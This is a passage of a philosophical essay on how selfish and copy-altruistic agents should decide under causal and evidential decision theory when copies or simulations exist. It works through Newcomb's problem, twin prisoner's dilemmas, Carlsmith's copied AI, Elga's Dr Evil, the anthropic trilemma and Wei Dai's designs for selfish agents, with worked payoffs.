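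But the advantage is negative when *p* is zero. A chooser who is sure that the others will take both boxes can't create a majority by herself, so she takes both too, and the real person leaves with $1,000. Sympathy for the real person therefore guarantees a good result only when there is one simulation, because her choice is then worth $1,000,000 to the real person whatever anyone else does.

### Twins in a prisoner's dilemma

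In Newcomb's problem, only the real person can win anything. In a prisoner's dilemma between twins, each has something to gain from the other. Cooper and colleagues use these payoffs in a story about two bank robbers who reason alike. Each must choose whether to cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying against the other:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 for each | 0 for her, 5 for her twin |
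| She defects | 5 for her, 0 for her twin | 2 for each |

In the full version, one twin has to choose twice, but the basic game is enough to show the effect of selfishness. Each twin starts with 2. A twin who cooperates loses 2 and gives the other twin 3, whatever the other does. Two cooperators therefore do better than two defectors, but either cooperator would do better still by defecting alone.

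A selfish causal reasoner defects, because by cooperating she would lose 2 and only her twin would gain 3. Being unsure which twin she is makes no difference, since she would lose 2 in either position. If she instead values each unit of her twin's payoff as much as *w* units of her own, cooperating is worth 3*w* − 2 to her, so she cooperates if *w* is above 2/3. If she values her twin's payoff as much as her own (*w* = 1), cooperating is worth 1 to her. Total and average copy-altruists agree here because there are two copies whatever they choose.

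A selfish evidential reasoner also treats her choice as evidence about her twin's. Let *r* be the amount by which her cooperating, rather than defecting, raises the probability that her twin cooperates. It is 1 if the twins always choose alike and 0 if her choice is no evidence about her twin's. By cooperating, she gives up 2 but raises what she expects to receive from her twin by 3*r*, so she cooperates if *r* is above 2/3.

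We can combine the two thresholds. Cooper and colleagues don't give this condition, but it follows directly from their payoffs. With concern *w*, a twin's own cooperation is worth 3*w* − 2 to her. Her twin's cooperation is worth 3 − 2*w*, because she gains 3 but also cares about the 2 that her twin gives up. An evidential reasoner therefore values cooperating at

(3*w* − 2) + *r*(3 − 2*w*),

and she cooperates when

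3(*r* + *w*) > 2(1 + *rw*).

A causal reasoner leaves out the second part of the sum, so we set *r* to zero for her, no matter how closely the twins' choices match.

| Correlation, *r* | Concern an evidential reasoner needs to cooperate |
|---|---|
| 0 | *w* above 2/3 |
| 1/4 | *w* above 1/2 |
| 1/2 | *w* above 1/4 |
| 2/3 | any *w* above 0 |
| 1 | any *w* above −1 |

The condition stays the same if we exchange *r* and *w*. For an evidential reasoner, a correlation of 1/2 therefore favours cooperation exactly as much as giving her twin's gains half the weight of her own. When the twins always choose alike, only a complete rival, who counts her twin's gain as an equal loss, has no reason to cooperate. Similarly, someone who cares about both twins equally cooperates at any correlation above −1, so she does the same whether she reasons causally or evidentially.

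Newcomb's problem with one simulation leads to a condition of the same form. If the chooser is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, she takes one box when

1,000(*r* + *w*) > 1 + *rw*,

where *r* is 2*R* − 1. The thresholds are much lower because the benefit is a thousand times the cost, compared with one and a half times in the twins' game.

### People who are only somewhat alike

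The size of the benefit matters especially when the two people are similar but not copies. Neal imagines two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who have each arranged for their employer to pay the other $1,000,000. At the last moment, each can cancel that payment and send herself $1,000 instead. David Lewis had argued that such a prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem in which each player's choice roughly predicts the other's.

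Alice knows nothing about Sue except that they come from the same population. If Alice cooperates, she learns a little about how people like her behave, which makes it slightly more likely that Sue cooperates. Suppose that Alice's knowledge of such people amounts to having already seen 2*a* of them choose, half cooperating and half defecting. Neal calculates that the probability that Sue cooperates is then higher by 1/(2*a* + 1) if Alice cooperates than if she defects.

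In the embezzlers' game, with a million at stake, a selfish evidential reasoner needs a difference of only 0.001, so she cooperates if her knowledge amounts to fewer than about 1,000 earlier cases. In the twins' game, two earlier cases, one in each direction, are enough to stop her from cooperating, because they reduce the correlation to 1/3, and she would then cooperate only if *w* were above 3/7. She therefore needs a partner who is much more like a copy in the twins' game than in the embezzlers' game.

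Neal thinks Alice should defect. He allows that she might prefer, other things being equal, for Sue to have the million. The causal argument for defecting still works as long as she cares less about this than about getting an extra $1,000 herself, which means *w* is below 0.001. Such partial concern only makes an evidential reasoner more willing to cooperate.

### Caring about "me" and caring about Dorothea

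Cooper and colleagues describe their twins, Dorothea and Theodora, as self-interested. But in their formal model, the final payoff is Dorothea's, and every simulation of Dorothea acts to increase it. The simulations are therefore loyal to a named person, which is different from each being selfish about "me".

To see the difference, suppose that both twins want Dorothea to do well, and that each thinks it equally likely that she is Dorothea or Theodora. If she is Dorothea, cooperating costs Dorothea 2. If she is Theodora, it gives Dorothea 3. A causal reasoner therefore values cooperating at

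½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = ½,

and she cooperates. She would do so whenever her credence in being Theodora was above 2/5.

This table gives the value of cooperating to a causal reasoner with different preferences:

| What the twin wants | She knows she is Dorothea | She knows she is Theodora | She thinks each equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most for herself | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| The most for Dorothea | −2 | 3 | ½ |
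| The most for both twins in total | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A causal reasoner needs to know which twin she is only if she is loyal to one of them in particular. A selfish twin defects whichever one she is, because cooperating would leave her worse off. A twin who cares about both of them cooperates in either position, because cooperating does more good than harm.

We can tell loyalty from selfishness by asking what a twin would want if she learned that she was Theodora. A selfish twin would want Theodora to do well, while a loyal one would still want Dorothea to do well. A physically selfish twin cares about whichever body is hers, though physical selfishness may sound like loyalty because it also attaches to a particular body. She defects, as does a psychologically selfish twin, because both twins exist and each has her own future.

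The outcome in the full version of Cooper and colleagues' example depends on the same distinction. Theodora chooses twice, without remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. In one version, Dorothea can model each of Theodora's choices as depending on three simulations of Dorothea. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so her credence that she is inside Theodora's reasoning is 6/7. This gives her a causal reason to cooperate, because her choice may help make Theodora stay silent.

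However, that reason depends on the simulations wanting Dorothea to go free. If each cared only about what happened to itself, cooperating would gain nothing in the six simulated positions and lose 2 in the seventh, for an expected value of −2/7, so Dorothea would always defect. She would also always defect if the simulations cared about her but gave her payoff less than about 57% of the weight she gives it herself.

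In another version, a drug may confuse Dorothea, and Theodora's overall chance of staying silent matches that of the drugged Dorothea. Here, Cooper and colleagues' method gives Dorothea a credence of 5/6 in being at one of Theodora's two choices. It values full cooperation at

⅚ × 0.6 − ⅙ × 2 = 1/6.

If the first term has weight *w*, the result is positive only when *w* is above 2/3, the same threshold as in the simple game. She is now more confident that she is inside Theodora's reasoning, but she must care about Dorothea just as much as before, because each of Theodora's choices has a smaller effect, with cooperation worth only 0.6 to Dorothea.

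The method relies on copies sharing one utility function, so it gives twins no reason to cooperate if each wants the most for itself.

### A selfish AI system and its twin

Carlsmith asks us to imagine being a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself and doesn't care about its copies. The authorities copy it perfectly, move the copy far away and give both exactly the same inputs. Each system can either send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself.

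A causal reasoner takes the $1,000. Carlsmith thinks this is crazy, because the two systems are certain to do the same thing unless a computer malfunctions. If one writes a message on its whiteboard, the same message appears on the other's. Even if someone offered them ten million dollars to write different things, they would fail. He concludes that either both systems send the money and have $1,000,000 each, or neither does and they have $1,000 each.

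Carlsmith also objects to the numbers a causal reasoner uses. Suppose the system is 99% sure that its copy will take the $1,000. It calculates that taking the $1,000 is worth $11,000 and sending the million is worth $10,000. But if it sends the million, it shouldn't expect to have only $10,000, because its copy will have sent a million too. He thinks it makes no sense to choose by comparing amounts the system shouldn't expect to receive.

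Uncertainty about which system it is cannot give a CDT agent a reason to send the money, because in both positions sending it benefits the other system and costs the sender $1,000. Carlsmith adds that the systems could even know which was which. One might see that its hat is blue and the other's is red, or the authorities might have changed one system's goals during the copying. He thinks they should still cooperate if their choices remained closely enough linked and cooperation was valuable enough.

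This is also a problem for a causal reasoner who does care about her copy but relies on not knowing which of the two she is. Cooper and colleagues give the example of twins wearing differently coloured shoes. If each twin gives credence only to positions in which she would see the colour she actually sees, causal reasoning may no longer support the plan that would have been best to adopt in advance. Their method therefore allows an agent to give some credence to positions in which she would observe something different. A twin looking at blue shoes might then have to reason as if she could be the one wearing red. An evidential reasoner doesn't have to do this, because she can know exactly who she is and still treat her choice as evidence about her twin's.

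A third approach lets a selfish agent cooperate without either step. Schwarz explains that supporters of functional decision theory judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent, and that their theory recommends staying silent in a prisoner's dilemma with a twin. Cooper and colleagues contrast theories of this general kind with their simulation argument, in which an agent affects either her own act or the prediction, depending on which position she is in. In the other theories, she chooses the result of reasoning that occurs in both places, so she affects both at once. A selfish twin who thinks of her choice this way compares 3 with 2 and cooperates.

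### Why the causalist still defects

A causalist can agree that the selfish systems will end up with $1,000 each and still say that each has chosen correctly. *Causal decision theory* (Joyce 2016) sets out the standard argument. Your choice won't affect your twin's, and whatever your twin does, you will spend less time in jail if you testify. On this view, the thought experiment accurately describes what selfish agents should do, and their poor result is no reason to change the theory.

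The causalist can also explain the numbers that Carlsmith objects to as measures of how much difference each act makes, not forecasts of what the system will have afterwards. Whatever probability the system gives to its copy's cooperation, taking the $1,000 comes out exactly $1,000 ahead. If the copy is in fact sending a million, the system would have had $1,001,000 by defecting. Carlsmith replies that the system could never have had that amount, because its copy would have defected too. They disagree about whether an outcome that cannot occur may still count against an act, and more facts about which system is which would not settle that.

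In another defence, Neal argues that cooperators don't do better than defectors among ordinary people. If embezzlers from one population are paired at random, those who cooperate end up $1,000 poorer on average than those who defect, because both are equally likely to have cooperative partners. Cooperators could do better only if partners came from the same group and some groups were more cooperative than others. Even then, he says, Alice should defect, because she can't choose which group she belongs to.

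Causal decision theorists often explain why one-boxers end up richer in Newcomb's problem by saying that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people. This defence doesn't carry over to copies. Suppose every player in a prisoner's dilemma is paired with an exact copy of herself, and each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. Every cooperator then ends up richer than every defector, but Carlsmith notes that nobody is rewarding irrationality. Causal decision theorists have to say instead that a cooperator is lucky to have a cooperative partner, even though her partner is exactly like her.

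Neal suggests that our discomfort with defecting is a moral intuition. We find it hard to imagine people who care nothing for each other, so we judge the players by standards the example rules out. That may explain some people's reactions to Alice and Sue, but not Carlsmith's, since he thinks a system that wants money only for itself should cooperate to get more of it.

One might also question whether Carlsmith has described two agents. Neal asks whether running an AI system and its duplicate on two computers, in identical artificial environments, would produce two conscious beings or one, and leaves the answer open. If there were only one, it would be sending the money to itself, so even a selfish causal reasoner could cooperate. But Carlsmith stipulates that each system wants money for itself and not for its copy, which makes sense only if there are two agents, at least by the time the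 money arrives.

The simplest way for a causalist to get the two systems to cooperate is to change their preferences. With Carlsmith's payoffs, each would send the million if it valued a dollar for the other more than a tenth of a cent for itself. A designer who expected the systems to meet their own copies could give them that much concern for each other without changing their decision theory, and each would end up with $1,000,000 instead of $1,000.

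## Threats to copies and choices that decide how many copies exist

A threat against someone's copy can move him even if he cares only about himself, because he may be the copy. The standard example comes from Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never misleads anyone. The Force has made an exact duplicate of him, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the battlestation, where he is reading the same message. The Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him if he doesn't.

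Suppose that torture has a value of −10, that surrendering has a value of −3 for the real Dr Evil, and that everything else counts as zero. If the man reading the message thinks he is equally likely to be either of the two, surrendering is worth ½ × (−3) = −1.5 to him and refusing is worth ½ × (−10) = −5. If he is selfish, he surrenders. The table gives the advantage of surrendering for this and other preferences:

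| What he cares about | Advantage under CDT | Advantage under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Himself (indexically selfish) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| The total for both copies | 3.5 | 7 |
| The average for both copies | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| Only the original Dr Evil | −1.5 | −3 |

Only someone loyal to the original refuses to surrender. If he is in fact Dup, he accepts torture because he gives his own pain no weight. Elga imagines Dr Evil boasting, before the message arrives, that he doesn't care what happens to any duplicates and would stay certain of being Dr Evil. Not caring about duplicates isn't enough to make him refuse, since a selfish Dup doesn't care about other people either. He must also be certain that he is Dr Evil, and Elga argues that he isn't entitled to that certainty.

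### How confident he should be that he is Dr Evil

SIA and SSA both give a credence of 1/2, because two copies exist whatever happens. Elga defends this figure with a story about a man named Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him however it lands. When he wakes, his credence in heads should be 10%, and it should remain 10% if he learns that he is Al. "Tails, and I am Al" is therefore nine times as likely as "heads, and I am Al".

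Elga then imagines that the researchers let only Al wake up if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, so he should still give heads a 10% chance. This makes "tails, and I am the duplicate" also nine times as likely as "heads, and I am Al." He is therefore equally likely to be either man if the coin landed tails, and the same follows for heads.

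In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objects that Elga treats ignorance as knowledge of the odds. A roulette player has good reason to give each slot the same probability. Someone wondering whether there will be a nuclear attack this century has no comparable reason to choose any exact number. Weatherson thinks Dr Evil's doubt about who he is resembles the second case. Symmetry requires Dr Evil to treat the two possibilities alike, but he could do that by giving each the same range of probabilities, such as 40% to 60%, or even 0% to 100%.

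On this view, the man who wakes in Elga's story can become less sure about the coin without leaning towards heads or tails. Weatherson compares him with Jane, who knows nothing about horses but knows that her neighbour Mack rolls a die to choose which of six horses to back. When she hears Mack celebrating, she learns that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won, so her ignorance about the race now affects her opinion of the die. Similarly, the man who wakes learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al.

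The objection may not change Dr Evil's decision. With these payoffs, a selfish man should surrender if his credence in being Dup is above 3/13, or about 23%. He should therefore surrender if his credence ranges from 40% to 60%. If it ranges from 20% to 80%, part of the range falls below the threshold, so he would need a further rule for choosing. If he compared the worst expected value of each act, he would still surrender, because −2.4 is better than −8. A total copy-altruist who reasons evidentially doesn't need a credence in being Dup, because she expects Dr Evil and Dup to make the same choice. Whichever of them she is, she compares −3 if both surrender with −10 if both refuse.

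Weatherson's other main objection uses the case of Morgan, who has infinitely many duplicates. Each has a serial number written invisibly on the left leg. Every fifty years their maker erases their memories and records the number of erasures on the right leg. If Morgan learned that her left number was 57, giving equal credence to every possible right number would make her certain that her right number was larger, since only 58 of the infinitely many possibilities are 57 or less. If she learned her right number first, she would be equally certain that the left was at least as large. Weatherson thinks this counts strongly against Elga's principle but does not refute it. Dr Evil, who has one duplicate, can avoid the problem by accepting the principle only for limited numbers of copies.

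Elga is uneasy about the verdict for a different reason. Dr Evil could have prepared for the threat by filling his battlestation with brains in vats, each in the same mental state as his own and each facing torture if it surrendered. He would then think he was probably one of the brains and refuse. With the payoffs above, a single brain is enough, because surrendering is then worth −13/3 to a selfish reader of the message and refusing −10/3. The Force could respond with thousands of duplicates, and Dr Evil with millions of brains. Elga dislikes the idea that the Earth's fate could depend on such a "brain race", but he keeps the principle that leads to it.

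### The "sim" button

Dr Evil builds his brains before anyone threatens him, while he still knows who he is. *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, an essay published under the name Pallas, describes someone who must decide whether to create copies when she may already be one.

A person called X sits at a computer with two buttons, "sim" and "not sim". If she presses "sim", the computer simulates a thousand identical copies of her, each facing what looks like the same choice. The simulated computers don't run simulations, so a copy's choice affects only her own reward. X receives 1 for pressing "sim" and 0.9 for "not sim", while each copy receives 0.2 for "sim" and 0.1 for "not sim". X and her copies are all selfish and will all choose alike. In a second version, meant to make the selfishness clearer, X gets $10 for "sim" or $9 for "not sim", each copy gets $2 or $1, and each wants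 only the money she herself will hold.

A selfish causal reasoner presses "sim" because she gains 0.1 by doing so whether she is X or a copy. She doesn't need to know how likely she is to be X.

A selfish evidential reasoner notices that her choice is evidence about who she is. If she presses "not sim", there are no copies, so she must be X and will receive 0.9. If she presses "sim", there are 1,001 people in her situation and only one of them is X. Her expected reward is then

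(1 + 1,000 × 0.2) ÷ 1,001 ≈ 0.201,

so she presses "not sim". SIA and SSA give the same result, because once she assumes a particular choice, she knows exactly how many copies there are. She doesn't need a thousand copies to be put off, either. With one copy, "sim" would be worth 0.6 to her, which is still less than 0.9.

Copy-altruists disagree with each other about the button, whichever decision theory they follow:

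| Preference | Value if all press "sim" | Value if X presses "not sim" | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indexically selfish | about 0.201 | 0.9 | Sim | Not sim |
| Copy-altruistic, total | 201 | 0.9 | Sim | Sim |
| Copy-altruistic, average | about 0.201 | 0.9 | Not sim | Not sim |
| Loyal to X | 1 | 0.9 | Sim | Sim |

The average copy-altruist refuses to press "sim" even if she reasons causally. If she is X, pressing it creates a thousand badly paid people and lowers the average by about 0.7. If she is a copy, pressing it raises the average by only 0.0001. Copies outnumber X by a thousand to one, but the expected loss is still larger than the expected gain.

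Several readers suggested that the problem would be harder for a causal reasoner if the copies' rewards were reversed, with 0.2 for "not sim" and 0.1 for "sim". A selfish causal reasoner who expects to press "sim" then thinks she is probably a copy, so she has a reason to press "not sim". But if she expects to press "not sim", she must be X, and "sim" is better. Her only stable choice is to randomise so that she is equally likely to be X or a copy. The choice between SIA and SSA made no difference to the original game, but here she presses "sim" with a probability of 1 in 1,000 under SIA and about half the time under SSA.

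### Managing the anthropic news

Causal decision theorists have long accused evidential reasoners of "managing the news". The charge, as Gallow explains it in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, is that an evidential reasoner prefers acts that give her good news about the world even when other acts would do more to improve it. Pressing "not sim" gives her the news that she is X, but X would have received more by pressing "sim".

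One reader of Pallas's essay compared this to destroying the evidence for global warming, which would make people expect less warming without reducing it. Another thought the comparison was right only if X's identity depends on physical continuity. If it depends on psychological continuity, each simulation has as good a claim to be X's future self as the person at the computer. Refusing to create the copies then changes more than what X knows, because it spares her many poor futures of her own.

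*The Anthropic Trilemma* (Yudkowsky 2009) describes the most extreme version of such news management. A person who exists as a computer program buys a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning, and suspends herself before the draw. If the ticket wins, her computer makes a trillion copies of her, wakes them for ten seconds to enjoy the news, and then merges them back into one. If it loses, she wakes up without being copied. If copies count equally, the winners have a combined weight of a trillion divided by a billion, or 1,000, against about 1 for the loser. She should therefore be 99.9% confident that she will see "You won!" when she wakes. Yudkowsky calls this an "anthropic psychic power" and is reluctant to believe in it.

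The other answers Yudkowsky considers also have problems. Bostrom suggested that the agent should expect to have won after five seconds but to have lost after fifteen, when the copies have merged. But anyone who sees a win at five seconds is almost certain still to have won at fifteen, so these expectations break the ordinary rule for combining probabilities. She could instead deny that she has any more reason to anticipate her own future experiences than a stranger's, but then she would have no basis for selfishness. If she denies that extra copies of an experience give it more weight, she may still get the same power over what she should expect to experience by making a trillion slightly different copies, who later forget their differences and merge. Yudkowsky notes that quantum branching avoids the puzzle because splitting and merging leave the total weight of the branches unchanged, but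 he doesn't see how to apply a similar rule to computer programs.

A small change to the story shows which agents would create copies in order to have won. Suppose that the draw is over but the player hasn't seen the result. At no cost, she can arrange for the computer to make a trillion copies of her present self if her ticket has won. Each copy will face the same choice, without any further effect, and then see that she has won. Seeing a win is worth 1 to whoever sees it, and seeing a loss is worth nothing. The table shows who has a reason to arrange the copying:

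| Preference | CDT | EDT with SIA | EDT with SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexically selfish | No | Yes | No |
| Copy-altruistic, total | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy-altruistic, average | No | Yes | No |

The selfish player in the middle column is managing the news. Arranging the copying raises her credence that she has won from one in a billion to 99.9%, although nothing she does can change the draw. With SSA, her credence is one in a billion either way. (Yudkowsky assumes a quantum lottery, in which every ticket wins in some branch. If all the branches belong to one world, SSA also favours the winners.) The total copy-altruist instead wants a trillion people to enjoy ten happy seconds, and her choice can bring that about.

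Armstrong tried to remove the puzzle by giving the player preferences that average over her copies. In *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* (2011), he tests these preferences with trades in chocolate. The player won't give up a bar now so that one copy can have two if she wins, because with a trillion copies those two bars would raise the average by only two trillionths of a bar. Nor should she give up a bar so that every copy can have two, since the chance of raising the average by two bars is only one in a billion. If she plans her trades before the draw, she never acts as though she expected to win. But an averaging agent who waits until after the draw and reasons with EDT and SIA does act that way, as the table shows.

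A defender of EDT and SIA can accept the verdict. DiGiovanni's argument for combining them, in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, gives no reason to exempt choices that affect how many copies exist. In the discussion of Pallas's game, one commenter defended a broad sense of "influence" in which pressing a button can determine who you have been all along. Yudkowsky describes how someone might embrace the lottery result. That person could say that the power is real, and that others can't detect it because it affects only what she experiences.

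The defender can also point out that in the money version of the button game, everyone who presses "not sim" leaves with $9, while all but one in 1,001 of those who press "sim" leave with $2. A causal reasoner will reply that we should compare games instead, since X leaves with $10 in every game where she presses "sim" and $9 in every game where she doesn't. Counting people supports the evidential reasoner and counting games supports the causal one, much as counting wakings supports thirders and counting experiments supports halfers. A selfish agent who cares about "me" could reasonably find counting people more relevant, but that count leaves out the thousand people who would not have existed if X had pressed "not sim". The comparison is fair only if we can say how those people's $2 compares with not existing.

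### What not existing is worth

Wei Dai raised a related question in a comment on *The Anthropic Trilemma*. If you know that someone will torture you in an hour, should you spend that hour making copies of yourself who won't be tortured, so that you have less reason to expect the pain? If torture is worth −10 and you make nine copies who have neutral lives, the total remains −10 but the average rises to −1. If none of the ten can tell which of them will be tortured, each selfish copy also has an expected value of −1. A copy-altruist who cares about the average would therefore give up a lot to make the copies, although making them spares nobody any pain.

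The value of not existing made no difference to the incubator bet, but it matters here because the "sim" button affects who exists. Let *z* be the value of not existing for each of the thousand possible copies. A total copy-altruist compares 201 for "sim" with 0.9 + 1,000*z* for "not sim", so she presses "sim" only if *z* is below 0.2001. The earlier table assumed *z* was zero. If she instead thinks a simulated life with a reward of 0.2 is worse than no life, she will not press "sim".

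An average copy-altruist leaves out people who don't exist, which has the same effect as giving each of them the average value for those who do. After "not sim", each of the thousand absent copies therefore counts as 0.9, so creating them with 0.2 each looks like a serious loss. A selfish evidential reasoner makes the same comparison, because she considers only positions in which she exists.

She could instead think of herself as one of 1,001 possible people, any of whom she might have been, and give not existing a value of zero. "Not sim" would then be worth 0.9 ÷ 1,001, or less than 0.001, while "sim" would still be worth 0.201, so she would press "sim". Her credence about who she is, given that she exists, would be the same as before, and she would still want the largest reward for herself.

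Zero is not obviously the right value for a selfish agent's nonexistence either. Armstrong uses it for a physically selfish Sleeping Beauty in worlds where only Snow White exists. Suppose Beauty has paid 60p for a coupon and the coin has landed heads. Read literally, these values put her at −60p if she exists and zero if she doesn't, so she should prefer not to exist. But Armstrong counts only her gains and losses on the bet, which is enough to find the price she would pay for the coupon. To find what she would pay to be created after heads, we would also need to know how much she valued the rest of her life. If she valued it at £1,000, for example, changing the machine's rules so that it always created her after heads, instead of half the time, would be worth about £250 to her before the coin toss.

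Armstrong offers a simple case of paying to increase the population as a rough model of spending money to prevent human extinction. Two people exist, and someone asks one of them, chosen at random, to pay $*Y* to add a third. Everyone values the third person's presence at $1, as a fact about the world rather than a private benefit. If each person cares only about their own cash, Armstrong values adding the third person at 1 − *Y*/3, since one of the three will have paid. If they also care about one another's cash, he values it at 1 − *Y*. At a price of $2, the selfish people therefore add a third person and the altruists don't.

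Dividing by three assumes that a selfish person could be the newcomer, who never has to pay. If she plans only for herself as one of the original two, she has a 1/2 chance of paying, so adding the newcomer is worth 1 − *Y*/2 to her and the most she will pay falls from $3 to $2. Once someone has asked her to pay, she knows that she bears the whole cost, and if she hasn't committed herself in advance, she will pay at most $1.

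Armstrong's figures also leave out how well off the newcomer will be. Suppose the original two have $10 each and the newcomer arrives with nothing. Even if adding her is free, average cash falls from $10 to about $6.67, and the $1 for her presence doesn't make up the loss, so selfish people who average over everyone they might be will now refuse to add her at any price. If she arrives with $10, they will pay up to $3, as in Armstrong's calculation. An altruist who adds up everyone's cash and gives not existing a value of zero will count the newcomer's $10 as a gain and pay up to $11, so at a price of $5 the altruists will now add her and the selfish people won't.

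## Whether selfish preferences survive reflection

An agent who knows she will soon have copies may be able to choose what her copies will want. Even if she is selfish, she may not want them to be selfish.

Wei Dai gives an example in the discussion of his essay *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011). An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the two copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for herself and 2 units for the other copy. If the egoist thinks she is equally likely to become either copy, taking the 1 unit has an expected value of ½ for her and giving the 2 units has an expected value of 1, so she wants the copy to give. But once the copy exists and knows that the choice is hers, she gains nothing by giving, so she takes the 1 unit. Evidential reasoning doesn't change her choice, because the other copy has no choice to make. Dai concludes that the egoist would want to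 turn herself into some other kind of agent before the copying.

### Three designs for a selfish agent

In his essay, Dai asks how someone could build selfishness into a decision-maker. He thinks building selfish AI systems would probably be a bad idea, but he also thinks ideas from AI design can help explain human selfishness. He describes three designs.

An agent of the first design, such as AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent, values its own perceptions. Before it is copied, both copies' experiences lie in its future, so it has reason to want both to go well. Afterwards, each copy has only its own perceptions and ignores the other's.

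An agent of the second design has fixed preferences about the world, which include a description detailed enough to identify the agent. Copying the agent doesn't change this description. If it fits only the original, both copies will serve the original, and if it fits both copies, each will care about both. Either way, they agree about which outcomes are better.

An agent of the third design starts by caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. Two copies in identical rooms would therefore care about each other until one saw a red wall and the other a green one.

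Dai asks which of these agents are reflectively consistent, meaning that they would not change their own way of deciding if they could. His test is counterfactual mugging, the case of the predictor who asks for money after tails and would have paid much more after heads if he had expected the agent to pay. With a fair coin, a payment of $100 and a prize of $10,000, a policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

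in advance. An agent of the first design refuses to pay after seeing tails, because it now gives the heads world a probability of zero. An agent of the third design refuses because it no longer cares about anyone who saw heads. Before the toss, both would have wanted to become agents who pay. Dai pairs the second design with updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy that was best before she made any observations. That agent pays and has no reason to change.

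However, an agent with the stable design is not indexically selfish. Its preferences use a description where a selfish person's would use "me", much as a nationalist might replace "my country" with the country's name. The agent favors whoever fits the description, and would still do so if it learned that it didn't fit the description itself.

Dai doesn't think people start out this way, since nobody is born with a detailed description of herself in her brain. One reader answered that a brain needs only a way of pointing to the person it belongs to. The reader compared this to a number that marks a position in a computer's files, which would lead to different data on a computer with different files. This explains how people can be selfish without a description of themselves, but it doesn't make their selfishness stable. After copying, the same pointer leads each copy to herself, so the copies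 disagree again.

If people are of the first or third kind, they could respond in several ways. Dai expects an AI system of the third kind to judge its values by its current values, and so to freeze them. A person might instead decide that it was a mistake to stop caring about others, and rewind her values. Suppose a copy has just seen a red wall. If she freezes her values, she will care about any copies made from her later, but not about the copy in the green room. If she rewinds them by one observation, she will care about the copy in the green room too, and if she rewinds them to before her first observation, she will care about everyone. Dai also considers a person who keeps her unstable way of deciding because she doesn't want her thinking to become too alien. He doesn't choose between these responses.

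### Changing the copies' values or their decision theory

An agent can sometimes get her copies to cooperate without making them care about each other. Suppose she will split into two copies who can do each other favours, with the same stakes as in the twins' prisoner's dilemma. The giver of a favour loses 2 and the receiver gains 3, so each copy gains 1 if both give. The agent counts both futures equally and wants the copies to exchange favours, but they would refuse if they were selfish causal reasoners.

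An agent could give its copies copy-altruistic values, or it could leave them selfish and give them a decision theory that takes into account correlations between their choices, such as evidential decision theory (EDT). Either change leads the copies to exchange favours, so someone watching the exchange couldn't tell which change the agent had made.

Now suppose one copy learns that she alone can gain 1 by making the other lose 10. A copy-altruist values this at 1 − 10 = −9 and declines. A selfish evidential reasoner accepts, because the other copy has no matching choice, so accepting is no longer evidence that the other will do the same to her.

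| What the agent gives her copies | Favours | Chance to take 1 | Total for both copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish values and CDT | Refuse | Take | −9 |
| Selfish values and EDT | Exchange | Take | −7 |
| Copy-altruistic values and either theory | Exchange | Decline | 2 |

With selfish evidential copies, the agent can expect an average of −3.5 for each future self, compared with 1 if she makes them copy-altruists. The copies of an agent of Dai's third design would behave like those in the middle row. They would exchange favours while they shared all their observations, but once one of them learned that she could take 1, she would stop caring about the other.

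The agent could also prevent the taking with a larger change to the decision theory, by having each copy follow the policy that looked best before she knew which copy she was. At that earlier point, taking is worth ½ × 1 − ½ × 10 = −4.5, so even a copy who wants everything for herself will decline. To get the results of copy-altruism from selfish copies, the agent therefore has to make them count correlated choices and also stop them from acting on their knowledge of which copy they are. The copies' wishes could still differ from a copy-altruist's. If a stranger were about to give one of them a prize and neither could influence which, a selfish copy would hope to get it herself, while a copy-altruist wouldn't care which of them got it.

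The agent could also make the copies care about each other only a little, so that each values a unit for the other as much as *w* units for herself. Taking is then worth 1 − 10*w* to a copy, so she declines if *w* is above 1/10. Evidential reasoners with that much concern would exchange favours and decline to take. In Dai's example, though, the copy gives only if *w* is above 1/2. Whenever *w* is below 1, a copy would refuse some sacrifice that the agent would want her to make. At *w* = 0.9, she won't give up 1 unit so that the other can have 1.1, because she values that at only 0.99. If the agent can't foresee which choices her copies will face and can change only how much they care, only equal concern will always lead them to choose as she would want.

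All this assumes that she counts both futures equally. A physically selfish agent, who cares only about the person with her present body, would do best to make both copies loyal to the original. The duplicate then gives the original a favour worth 3 and receives nothing in return, so the original gets 3 instead of the 1 she would get from an exchange. This is Dai's second design, with a description that fits only one body. Both kinds of selfish agent therefore have reason to replace "me" in their copies' preferences, but only the agent who counts both futures equally has reason to make the copies kind to each other. So far, neither has any reason to make them kinder to strangers.

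### When a selfish agent would want to change

In a note on the difference between physical and psychological selfishness, Armstrong gives his opinion that selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents who can change their definition of it will want to. The favours example supports this for an agent who hasn't yet split, but not for a copy who has just learned that she can take 1, since she would only lose by becoming an altruist.

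Armstrong's thought experiment shows why the timing matters. He imagines a mystical brand that compels its bearers to cooperate with one another. A causal reasoner who already exists would refuse the brand, because taking it wouldn't cause anyone else to take it. But an ancestor of several agents would want all of them to take every such brand they could find.

The ancestor can't trust selfish copies to follow her plan, because Armstrong's principle of diachronic consistency doesn't cover them. Armstrong suggests that an agent might commit her future self by leaving money with a third party, making a public promise or rewiring her own motives. With selfish copies, the ancestor would have to change what they want, or take away their choice, before they separated.

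### What most future agents will be like

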